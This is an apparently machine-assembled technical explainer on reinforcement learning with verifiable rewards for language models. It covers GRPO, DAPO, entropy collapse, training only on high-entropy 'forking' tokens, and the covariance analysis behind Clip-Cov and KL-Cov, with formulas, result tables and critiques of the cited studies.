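# Restricting Reinforcement Learning Updates to Selected Tokens: High-Entropy Tokens, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

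## How reinforcement learning updates a model token by token, and why its choices narrow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose final answer a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the text in the right answers and lowers it for the text in the wrong ones. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in ordinary RLVR every token of an answer contributes to the update.

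In mid-2025 two groups proposed to change that. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained only on the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained on nearly all tokens as usual but restricted the updates from well under 1% of them, because they blamed those updates for making the model's choices less random. They called their two versions Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Both proposals make small changes to the same training procedure, so this section explains that procedure first.

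### From a prompt to an update

A round of training begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt q, the model generates a group of G responses, often 8 or 16. The model acts as a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the text so far. The software draws the next token at random from that distribution, so the responses in a group differ.

A checker then compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs unit tests if the task is code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it as a deterministic verifier that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. The checker ignores the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right answer through flawed steps receives the same 1 as a sound derivation.

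These marks become an advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than the rest of its group. The usual formula comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here R_i is the reward of response i. Responses with the rarer outcome in a group each carry more weight. If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are right, each right response has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65.

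The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A limit on how far it may go comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

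where o_t is the token at position t, o_{<t} is everything before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The ratio r_t compares the token's probability now with its probability when the model sampled it. It starts at 1 and drifts, because the algorithm usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses. With the customary ε of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has grown by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has shrunk by 20%. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided: if a step has moved a token in the wrong direction, the pull back stays in force. Without any such restraint the policy can lurch. On the robot tasks Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result, and the version without clipping or penalty came out at −0.39,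 against 0.82 for clipping at 0.2.

PPO estimates the advantage with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, but it keeps the clipping.

### What DAPO changed

Wang and colleagues built their method on a modified GRPO called DAPO, and Cui and colleagues used its training problems and took one of its changes as a baseline. The algorithm comes from *DAPO* (2025), a report by a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and researchers still build on it, as in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). Write L_{i,t} for the clipped term above, for token t of response i, and n_i for the number of tokens in that response. With i running over the G responses and t over the tokens of each, the two objectives are then

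$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\big(L_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

$$J_{\mathrm{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n_1+\dots+n_G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big]$$

The subtracted term in GRPO is a penalty, with weight β, on the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen reference copy of the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. DAPO drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

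DAPO also splits the clipping limit in two. The lower limit stays at 0.2 and the upper one rises to 0.28, a change known as clip-higher. The team's own example shows why they wanted it. Under a limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 in one round, while for a token at 0.9 the ceiling is 1.08, which is no ceiling at all. Likely tokens can therefore run to near-certainty and unlikely ones creep. An upper limit of 0.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128, which looks trivial but compounds: growing at the limit every round, it would need about ten rounds to get from 1% to 10%, against thirteen before. The team left the lower limit alone because they expected a wider one to drive some tokens to zero. (Both limits affect how random the policy stays, as *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports.)

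GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so in a pair of responses with 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, each token in the shorter one has ten times the weight of a token in the longer one. DAPO gives all 11,000 tokens the same weight. The DAPO team had seen overlong responses fill up with gibberish and repetition that GRPO's averaging barely penalized, and the model's randomness rose in an unhealthy way as a result.

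DAPO also discards prompts for which the model's sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch is filled with prompts that have mixed results. A separate penalty applies to responses that approach the limit of 20,480 tokens, and it grows over the last 4,096.

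The team added these pieces one at a time to plain GRPO on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Plain GRPO reached 30%. Accuracy rose to 36% when truncated responses were ignored, 38% with clip-higher, 41% with the length penalty, 42% with token-level averaging and 50% with prompt filtering. Clip-higher, the piece aimed at randomness, accounts for 2 of the 20 points, though the credit each piece gets partly depends on the order in which they were added.

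### One mark, thousands of tokens

These changes do not alter the advantage itself. Shao and colleagues gave every token in a response the same normalized reward, and DAPO does too. When Wang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with ordinary DAPO, its answers to the AIME 2024 problems averaged 9,644 tokens. For an answer of that length, one bit of information, whether the answer is right or wrong, determines whether the update pushes the probabilities of some 9,600 token choices up or down. A few of those choices may have determined the solution method, but many more completed a word or closed a bracket. The update reinforces any false start that the model abandoned on the way to a correct answer, and it discourages the sound early steps of a wrong answer along with the mistake that followed.

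Giving every token in an answer the same advantage does less harm than it may seem. A token that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is pushed in both directions, and over many samples the pushes largely cancel. Equal advantages also don't produce equal changes. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score the model converts to a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token to which the model already gave 99% has little left to gain. The signal is still crude, which raises the question of which tokens should receive it. Shao and colleagues also tried grading every reasoning step separately, but that requires a second trained model to do the grading. Selecting tokens keeps the single grade for the whole answer and changes only which tokens it is applied to.

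### Token entropy and its collapse

To select tokens by the model's uncertainty, one needs a number for uncertainty. Token entropy supplies it:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

The sum runs over the V tokens of the vocabulary, and p_{t,j} is the probability of token j at position t. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.056 if the model gives 99% to one token and 1% to another, and 0.693 if it splits its probability evenly between two tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens the model is effectively choosing between, which is 1.06 in the first case and exactly 2 in the second.

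Wang and colleagues stress that entropy is a property of the position, not of the word drawn there. The same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next. In the first example, the entropy is still 0.056 even if the model happens to draw the 1% token.

Token entropy, averaged over all positions in a batch of responses, measures how random the policy is overall. In RLVR, this average tends to fall towards zero, which is called entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe it as probability mass concentrating on a limited subset of tokens. The DAPO team noticed it in their first runs with plain PPO and GRPO, where the responses in some groups were nearly identical.

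Cui and colleagues measured how fast entropy falls during training. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy term or a KL penalty. Averaged over the 11 runs, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these had risen to 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training changed little. They interpret this as a trade-off, in which the model gains accuracy by losing entropy, and fitted a formula to it. The timing alone does not establish a trade-off, because a model that improves quickly and then levels off would have a similar accuracy curve whatever its entropy did. Cui and colleagues also note that other groups, with different starting models or data, saw different entropy patterns.

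Entropy falls because updates mostly reinforce tokens the model already favours. Probabilities at a position sum to one, so when a right answer contains a token the model favoured at 90% and the update raises it to 95%, the combined probability of the alternatives halves, from 10% to 5%. Raising the probability of a rare token has the opposite effect on entropy, but the policy seldom samples rare tokens, so there are fewer chances to reward them. When Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates on each batch, with both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell faster with more updates. Rewards on the training problems also rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests gained less than one percentage point.

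If a model's choices narrow so far that all its responses to a prompt give the same answer, GRPO can't learn from that prompt, because the responses earn the same reward and their advantages are zero. Jin and colleagues also found that calibration got worse. After training, their model assigned higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two shrank.

### Average accuracy and success in many tries

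Researchers score the results in two ways. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over k sampled responses per problem. DAPO's 50% on AIME 2024, for example, is an avg@32. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. One model can beat another on pass@k while scoring lower on avg@k. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has an avg@16 of 30% and a pass@16 of 99.7%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both.

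Pass@k is a sign of exploration because RLVR can reinforce only what the policy samples. If a model fails a problem in all 16 tries, the group's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, but a single success gives the algorithm a correct response to reinforce. A policy that has narrowed to one approach per problem may score well on average but no longer produce these occasional successes on problems it usually fails.

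Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare trained models with their base models. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128, although the trained version was ahead at k = 1. When k is large, a model may reach a correct mathematics answer by lucky guessing. To check for this, they read the responses to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, so guessing explains little of the result there.

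Pass@k depends on more than entropy, however. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its distributions, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lost entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. In a more recent comparison of training methods, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter models ranked differently by entropy than by either accuracy or pass@64. DAPO had the best accuracy on the MATH500 test when the model always took its most probable token (77.2%), but two other methods had a higher pass@64 (94.8% and 94.0%, against 92.6% for DAPO).

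### The entropy bonus

One way to keep entropy from falling too far is to add an entropy bonus, the policy's entropy times a coefficient, to the quantity the algorithm maximizes. The PPO objective of Schulman and colleagues allows for this term. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect on entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than that of the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference model also steadied entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

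Fixing the coefficient in advance may be part of the problem. Jin and colleagues tested an adaptive bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below a floor and grows stronger for as long as entropy stays there. They set the floor at the model's entropy before training. With this bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without a bonus. The comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that a bonus can work.

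Wang and colleagues object to the entropy bonus because it raises entropy at every position, including the large majority where the model is finishing a word or an expression and should be certain. Changing the coefficient would not fix this. The model did far better when they raised the sampling temperature only at the uncertain positions than when they raised it only at the others, where a higher temperature could turn its output into nonsense.

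## The case for training only on high-entropy tokens

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Tsinghua University, first measured how token entropy varies across positions in a text. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reason at length before answering the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of these positions and above 0.672 at 20%.

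If the model were choosing between only two tokens, an entropy of 0.672 would correspond to a split of about 60% to 40%, and an entropy of 0.01 to about 99.87% to 0.13%. So the model was nearly certain of the next token at half of the positions, while at a fifth of them it was split almost evenly between two tokens or was choosing among several. They proposed training only on that fifth.

### Where the model hesitates

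They took every token that occurred more than 100 times, averaged its entropy over all its occurrences, and listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The high list contains many connectives that change the direction of the argument ("wait", "however", "unless"), continue it ("thus", "also") or give a reason ("since", "because"). It also includes words that open a mathematical step, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The low list consists mostly of fragments of source code, pieces of mathematical expressions and word endings, such as the one that follows "denomin", where the model has little choice about what comes next.

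Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forking tokens because they think the reasoning can branch at these points, while low-entropy tokens continue along the branch already taken. They add that most tokens lie between these extremes and do some of both. A high-entropy position can also be a choice between "thus" and "so", which doesn't change the argument, and critics have since questioned how well entropy identifies the decisions that matter.

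"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" attributes the lopsided distribution of entropy across tokens to pretraining. A language model has trained on so much text, and must write so fluently, that grammar and spelling determine most of its tokens. In robot control, researchers usually draw each action from a bell curve whose width they set in advance, so every action has the same entropy and there is no reason to single out a few.

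To test the idea of forks, Wang and colleagues gave the two groups of positions separate sampling temperatures:

$$p'_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_t}{T'_t}\right), \qquad T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\mathrm{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672 \\ T_{\mathrm{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here z_t is the vector of raw scores at position t. Wang and colleagues held one temperature at 1, varied the other, and recorded the average score on the two AIME years. Raising the temperature at the forks gave far better scores than raising it elsewhere, which their argument against the entropy bonus depends on. Accuracy also fell much more when they lowered the temperature at the forks than when they lowered it at the other positions. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version adds that a moderate increase at the forks improved performance.

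Much of this contrast follows from arithmetic. Where the model gives 99.87% to one token, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. Doubling it raises the chance of the other token from 0.13% to about 3.5%, so over 1,000 such positions the model would pick that token about 35 times instead of once, and many of those picks would produce misspelled words or broken formulas. Any text with the same spread of entropy would probably give a similar result. The loss of accuracy from a lower temperature at the forks is more informative, because choosing the most probable token more often might have been expected to work at least as well. Still, the test concerns how a finished model samples its answers, and that is a separate question from which tokens it should learn from.

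### What training changes

Wang and colleagues next tested whether RLVR changes which positions are forks, where the model's entropy is high. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with ordinary DAPO and had the finished model answer six sets of mathematics problems, 16 times each. They then ran earlier checkpoints over the same responses and identified the 20% of positions where each checkpoint's entropy was highest. After 16 steps, the selection still shared 98.9% of its positions with the base model's. The overlap was 93.0% at step 160 and 86.67% at the end, after 1,360 steps. Two unrelated selections of 20% would share only about a fifth of their positions, so training left the set of high-entropy positions largely unchanged.

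It did change how uncertain the model was at those places. Entropy rose most at the positions where the base model had been least sure, and it barely moved at the positions where the base model had been confident. (That entropy rose at all sets this run apart from the collapse seen with plain GRPO. DAPO's clip-higher was active, and Wang and colleagues observed that the tokens whose probability ratios run highest, which are the ones a raised upper limit lets through, tend to have high entropy.)

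They read this as a sign that RLVR mainly changes choices about which the base model was already uncertain. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, since near-certain tokens get only tiny gradients. Either way, if training mostly changes the model at a fifth of the positions, one can restrict training to those positions and see what is lost.

### The entropy mask

The modified algorithm generates responses, marks them and computes advantages exactly as DAPO does. It then computes the entropy at every position of every response, using the policy under training even if a slightly older copy sampled the text. Next it ranks all positions in the batch and finds the threshold τ that separates the top 20% from the rest. Finally it multiplies each token's term in the objective by 1 if its entropy reaches τ and by 0 if it does not:

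$$J_{\mathrm{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n_1+\dots+n_G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\big[H_{i,t}\ge\tau\big]\,L_{i,t}\Big]$$

The clipped term L_{i,t} and the response lengths n_i are the same as in DAPO. The indicator, written 𝟙, is the mask.

The threshold is set by rank within each batch, so its entropy value changes as the model changes. If entropy fell everywhere, the mask would still select 20% of the tokens, including some at positions where the next token was nearly certain. Tokens below the threshold stay in the text as context for later ones. Their probabilities can also change, because updates based on the forking tokens alter parameters that all positions share.

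The divisor in front of the sums still counts all tokens, including those the mask removes. For example, suppose the model gives one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, each five tokens long. The rewards are 1 and 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A token's weight is the number that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. At the first gradient step, all probability ratios equal 1, so each token's weight is its advantage divided by 10.

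| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropies | 0.02, 0.95, 0.00, 0.10, 0.30 | 1.20, 0.05, 0.40, 0.00, 0.01 |
| Weights in DAPO | +0.1 on all five | −0.1 on all five |
| Weights with the mask | 0, +0.1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The top 20% of ten tokens is two tokens, so τ is 0.95. These two tokens keep their weight of 0.1 because the formula still divides by all ten. If it divided by only the two that remain, their weights would rise to 0.5, and one could suspect that the method works by training five times harder on the forks. The mask itself only removes the other tokens' contributions to the gradient. However, Adam-family optimizers, the usual choice for language models, scale each step by the recent size of the gradient, so removing those contributions can increase the forks' effect on each step.

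The method ranks tokens across the whole batch, so whether it selects a token depends on the other responses. In the example, if the third token of the wrong answer had an entropy of 1.05 instead of 0.40, it would displace the forking token of the right answer, and the right answer would contribute nothing to the update. In a batch of realistic size, every response will probably contribute some tokens, but responses with many high-entropy tokens will contribute more than 20% of their tokens and those with few will contribute less.

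### Little saving in computation

Using only a fifth of the tokens in the update does not cut the compute for training to a fifth. The model still has to write every response in full, because the checker needs the final answer and each token depends on the ones before it. Generation is often the main bottleneck in this kind of training, according to *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for Hugging Face's TRL training library, and the mask does not shorten it.

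The software also cannot determine which tokens to drop until it has run the model over the whole text, because it needs the entropy at every position to find the threshold. The code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* runs the model over complete responses to get the log-probabilities, and it counts all response tokens for the DAPO divisor. EasyDeL, another open training library, computes the loss for every token before it finds the threshold and builds the mask.

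The remaining step is the backward pass, in which the software traces the loss back through the network to compute gradients. A forking token's gradient runs back through the attention layers to the earlier positions it drew on, so the masked positions are still part of the calculation. Software could skip them at the output layer, where the model turns its internal state into probabilities for the vocabulary, but that is one layer of many. Wang and colleagues report no saving in time or memory, so the argument for the mask is about what the model learns. Their masked models also wrote longer answers than the unmasked ones, which adds computation to each round of training.

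The libraries do not all implement the same method. In TRL, the mask is off by default, and setting the fraction of tokens to keep turns it on. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a configuration for replicating Wang and colleagues that sets this fraction to 0.2. The configuration leaves out DAPO's prompt filtering, which TRL does not support, although the filtering brought the largest single gain in the DAPO team's own tests. The open-source project OpenDILab ranks tokens within each response instead of across the batch, so the update includes the top 20% of tokens from every response. In the ten-token example, this would guarantee that the update includes the right answer.

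### Results at three model sizes

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3 base models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each once with ordinary DAPO and once with the mask at 20%. They trained on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Both versions used DAPO's usual clipping and length limits, with 16 gradient steps per batch of 512 and no entropy bonus. Clip-higher was active in both, so any gain from the mask was in addition to the effect of clip-higher.

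They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each problem at temperature 1. Each cell below shows the avg@16 accuracy, in percent, of the model trained on all tokens, followed by that of the model trained on the top 20%.

| Test | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.33 → 34.58 | 45.21 → 50.42 | 55.83 → 63.54 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.42 → 26.25 | 38.13 → 42.92 | 45.63 → 56.67 |
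| AMC 2023 | 77.81 → 77.19 | 89.53 → 91.56 | 91.88 → 94.22 |
| MATH500 | 89.24 → 89.70 | 92.23 → 93.59 | 94.36 → 94.88 |
| Minerva | 39.77 → 40.26 | 42.16 → 43.20 | 45.70 → 45.82 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.67 → 57.43 | 61.14 → 64.62 | 66.16 → 69.02 |
| Average accuracy | 53.71 → 54.23 | 61.40 → 64.39 | 66.59 → 70.69 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 4,022 → 5,508 | 4,752 → 7,628 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

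Discarding 80% of the tokens did no visible harm at any model size. Scores with and without the mask were nearly the same at 8B. The mask raised the average score by 3 points at 14B and by 4 at 32B, with the largest gain, 11.04 points, on AIME 2025.

The 32B model's 11-point gain on AIME 2025 is very unlikely to be luck in sampling the answers. One year of the AIME has 30 problems, so each score is based on 480 answers, and the gain amounts to 272 correct answers instead of 219. For a fixed set of 30 problems, the standard error is at most 2.3 points for one score and at most 3.2 points for the difference between two scores. The 11-point gain is more than three times the latter. The 14B gains of about 5 points in both years are hard to explain by sampling luck alone, while the 8B gains of around 1 point are too small to distinguish from it.

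Wang and colleagues see a scaling trend in these numbers and suggest that the mask could help larger models even more. They suppose that the 8B model lacks the capacity to benefit from more exploration. The average gains do rise with size, from 0.5 to 3.0 to 4.1 points, but this covers only three model sizes from one family, and most of the increase from 14B to 32B comes from two AIME exams of 30 problems each. On MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the mask helped more at 14B than at 32B. A ceiling effect could explain this for MATH500, where both 32B models score above 94%, but scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench leave plenty of room for improvement.

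### Other fractions of the tokens

Wang and colleagues also tried fractions other than 20%. On the 8B model, keeping 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens made little difference. On the two larger models, accuracy fell slightly when they cut the fraction from 20% to 10%, and clearly when they raised it to 100%, which is ordinary DAPO. They conclude that the exact fraction matters little within a reasonable range, but caution that the best value might differ in another setting.

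They also trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy fell well below that of the other runs, even though this run used four times as many tokens as the main method. This shows that low-entropy tokens cannot replace high-entropy ones, though they tested it on the 8B model, where the mask had brought almost no gain. The further claim that including low-entropy tokens in the update does harm depends on the comparison between training on 20% and 100% of tokens at 14B and 32B.

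In this series, Wang and colleagues did not run the obvious control of training on a randomly chosen 20% of the tokens. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain in the larger models comes from choosing uncertain positions and how much from using fewer tokens.

Wang and colleagues explain their results in terms of exploration. A model that keeps high entropy at the forks samples more varied solutions. Average entropy stayed highest when they trained on the top 20% of tokens. It was lower with the top 10%, 50% or 100% from early in training until accuracy began to level off, and much lower with the bottom 80%. They think that low-entropy tokens contribute nothing to exploration and may reduce it, and that training on only the top 10% excludes some tokens that do contribute.

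The account fits the 32B results but is harder to reconcile with the 8B results. The 20% run also kept the most entropy at 8B, but accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's limited capacity may be the reason, though they did not test this. The mask may also have led to both higher entropy and better accuracy at 32B without either causing the other.

### Code problems and a Llama model

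Wang and colleagues trained the 32B models only on mathematics, then tested whether the gains carried over to programming, using LiveCodeBench problems dated August 2024 to February 2025. The models trained on the highest-entropy 10% and 20% of tokens both beat the one trained on all tokens. The size of the advantage is uncertain because they smoothed the noisy accuracy curves over windows of ten points and gave no final scores.

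Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning tends to carry over to new tasks, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, tends towards memorization. Based on their own result, Wang and colleagues suspect that the forks explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the one word in the example, even at the forks, whereas RLVR preserved or raised entropy there in their runs. They did not measure what supervised fine-tuning does to forking tokens, so this remains a conjecture.

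Wang and colleagues also tested one model from outside the Qwen3 family, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had to be fine-tuned before RLVR could work. The base model solved about 1% of the training problems and soon fell into repeating words. So they had Qwen3-32B write solutions to the training problems and fine-tuned the Llama model on 10,000 correct ones, which left 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning. The masked version again scored higher on AIME 2024 and wrote longer answers, but both versions scored low, and Wang and colleagues call these results less convincing than those on Qwen3. The run is also not fully independent of Qwen, because the Llama model had just learned to reason by imitating a Qwen model and may have picked up some of its forks from it.

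### Longer answers and single runs

The masked models wrote longer answers at every size, by an average of 1,486 tokens at 8B, 2,876 at 14B and 1,378 at 32B. On AIME 2025, the masked 14B model averaged 12,060 tokens per answer, 71% more than the unmasked model's 7,057. Longer answers give a model room to check its steps or start again after a mistake, which may raise accuracy whichever tokens it trained on. The mask might therefore help only by making answers longer, and a simpler change that lengthened them as much might work as well.

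The results give this explanation some support. For the 32B model, the six tests rank in the same order by increase in answer length and by gain in accuracy: AIME 2025, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench, AMC, MATH500 and Minerva. The accuracy gains range from 11.04 points on AIME 2025 to 0.12 on Minerva. For the 14B model, the two rankings differ only in the order of the two AIME tests. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because hard problems both call for longer answers and leave more room for improvement.

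Across model sizes, gains in accuracy do not track increases in answer length. The 32B model gained the most accuracy with the smallest increase in length. The 8B model's answers grew slightly more, but its accuracy rose by only half a point. The 14B model's answers grew twice as much, but it gained less accuracy than the 32B model. Extra length alone evidently does not produce a fixed gain in accuracy. The mask may still need longer answers to work, because a model whose entropy stays high at words like "wait" will probably write them more often, and each one starts another stretch of reasoning. Separating the effect of the mask from that of length would require comparing masked and unmasked models at equal answer lengths, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

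Wang and colleagues also mention no repeated runs and give no error bars. Averaging over 16 answers per problem reduces the effect of chance when testing a finished model, but it doesn't show how much two training runs with the same recipe would differ. The gap at 32B may be partly due to a poor baseline run, since they remark that dropping the low-entropy tokens made training at this size more stable. A second run of each version would have helped show whether DAPO is usually unstable at 32B or just happened to be in this run. Outsiders also cannot easily check the scores on the original models, because Wang and colleagues have linked no trained weights to the paper's Hugging Face page, where a reader asked for them.

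In June 2025, Wang and colleagues presented the 32B scores, 63.5% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% on AIME 2025, as the state of the art only among models trained by RLVR directly from a base model with fewer than 600 billion parameters. They then raised the limit on response length from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the masked 32B model, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 68.12%. They did not do the same for the model trained on all tokens, so the additional 4.6 points reflect the higher limit and further training and are not evidence for the mask.

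## Why a few tokens may drive the fall in entropy: the covariance argument

The entropy mask selects tokens by how uncertain the model is at their position. Cui and colleagues instead looked for the tokens whose updates lower entropy the most. They used a formula for how one training step changes the policy's entropy, adapted from an analysis by Jiacai Liu. Under this formula, entropy falls when the better results come from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and rises when they come from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

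### How a training step changes entropy at one position

At a given position in a text, the softmax function turns the logit z_a of each token a into a probability:

$$p_a = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

Suppose a training step changes each logit by a small amount Δz_a. To a good approximation, the probabilities then change by

$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Big)$$

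The sum is the probability-weighted average change in the logits. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The entropy H changes in turn by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \log p_a\,\Delta p_a$$

(The derivative contains another term, but it drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero.) Entropy therefore falls when probability moves from an unlikely token to a likely one, and rises when it moves the other way. Putting the first approximation into the second gives the lemma on which the rest depends:

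$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a p_a \log p_a\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Big) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. Here it covers all the tokens the model could write at this position, each weighted by its probability. If a step raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

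### From logits to advantages

The lemma holds whatever causes the logits to change, so applying it to reinforcement learning requires knowing how the training algorithm changes them. Let A_a be the advantage of token a, which is the expected reward if the model writes a at this position minus the average expected reward there. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, the advantages sum to zero.

In the plain policy gradient, which has no clipping, the model draws a token b and the update follows the gradient of log p_b, multiplied by A_b. With respect to logit z_a, that gradient is 1 − p_a if a is the token drawn and −p_a if it is not. Averaging over all possible draws, with learning rate η, gives

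$$\Delta z_a = \eta\sum_b p_b\big(\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p_a\big)A_b = \eta\,p_a\Big(A_a-\sum_b p_b A_b\Big) = \eta\,p_a A_a$$

The factor p_a is there because the model draws likely tokens more often, which gives the update more chances to push them. Inserted into the lemma, this yields the first theorem:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\ p_a A_a\big)$$

The second theorem concerns the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far it moves the policy's distribution and not by how far it moves the parameters. This rescaling cancels the factor p_a, so each logit changes by ηA_a:

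$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\ A_a\big)$$

In these formulas, entropy falls only if the model tends to be right where it is confident. The algorithm often reinforces likely tokens because they appear often in right answers, but this alone doesn't lower entropy, since they appear often in wrong answers too. If a token's advantage were unrelated to its probability, both covariances would be zero and, to this approximation, entropy would not change. Cui and colleagues interpret the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated.

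An extreme case is a training method that rewards a response for its own average log-probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that this reward makes the covariance positive by definition, so each update lowers entropy whether or not the answers are right.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the model can write one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the answer will be right only if it writes the first. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Because they average to zero, the covariance in the second theorem is simply the average of log-probability times advantage:

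$$0.7(-0.357)(0.3) + 0.2(-1.609)(-0.7) + 0.1(-2.303)(-0.7) \approx 0.31$$

Entropy falls. But if only the third token leads to a right answer, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and the covariance is about −0.15, so entropy rises.

We can check the approximation with a step of size 0.1 in the first case. The logits change by +0.03, −0.07 and −0.07, the probabilities become 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, and the entropy drops from 0.802 to 0.770. The exact change is about −0.032, close to the −0.031 that the formula predicts.

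| | Only the first token is right | Only the third token is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 |
| Covariance, natural policy gradient | 0.312 | −0.150 |
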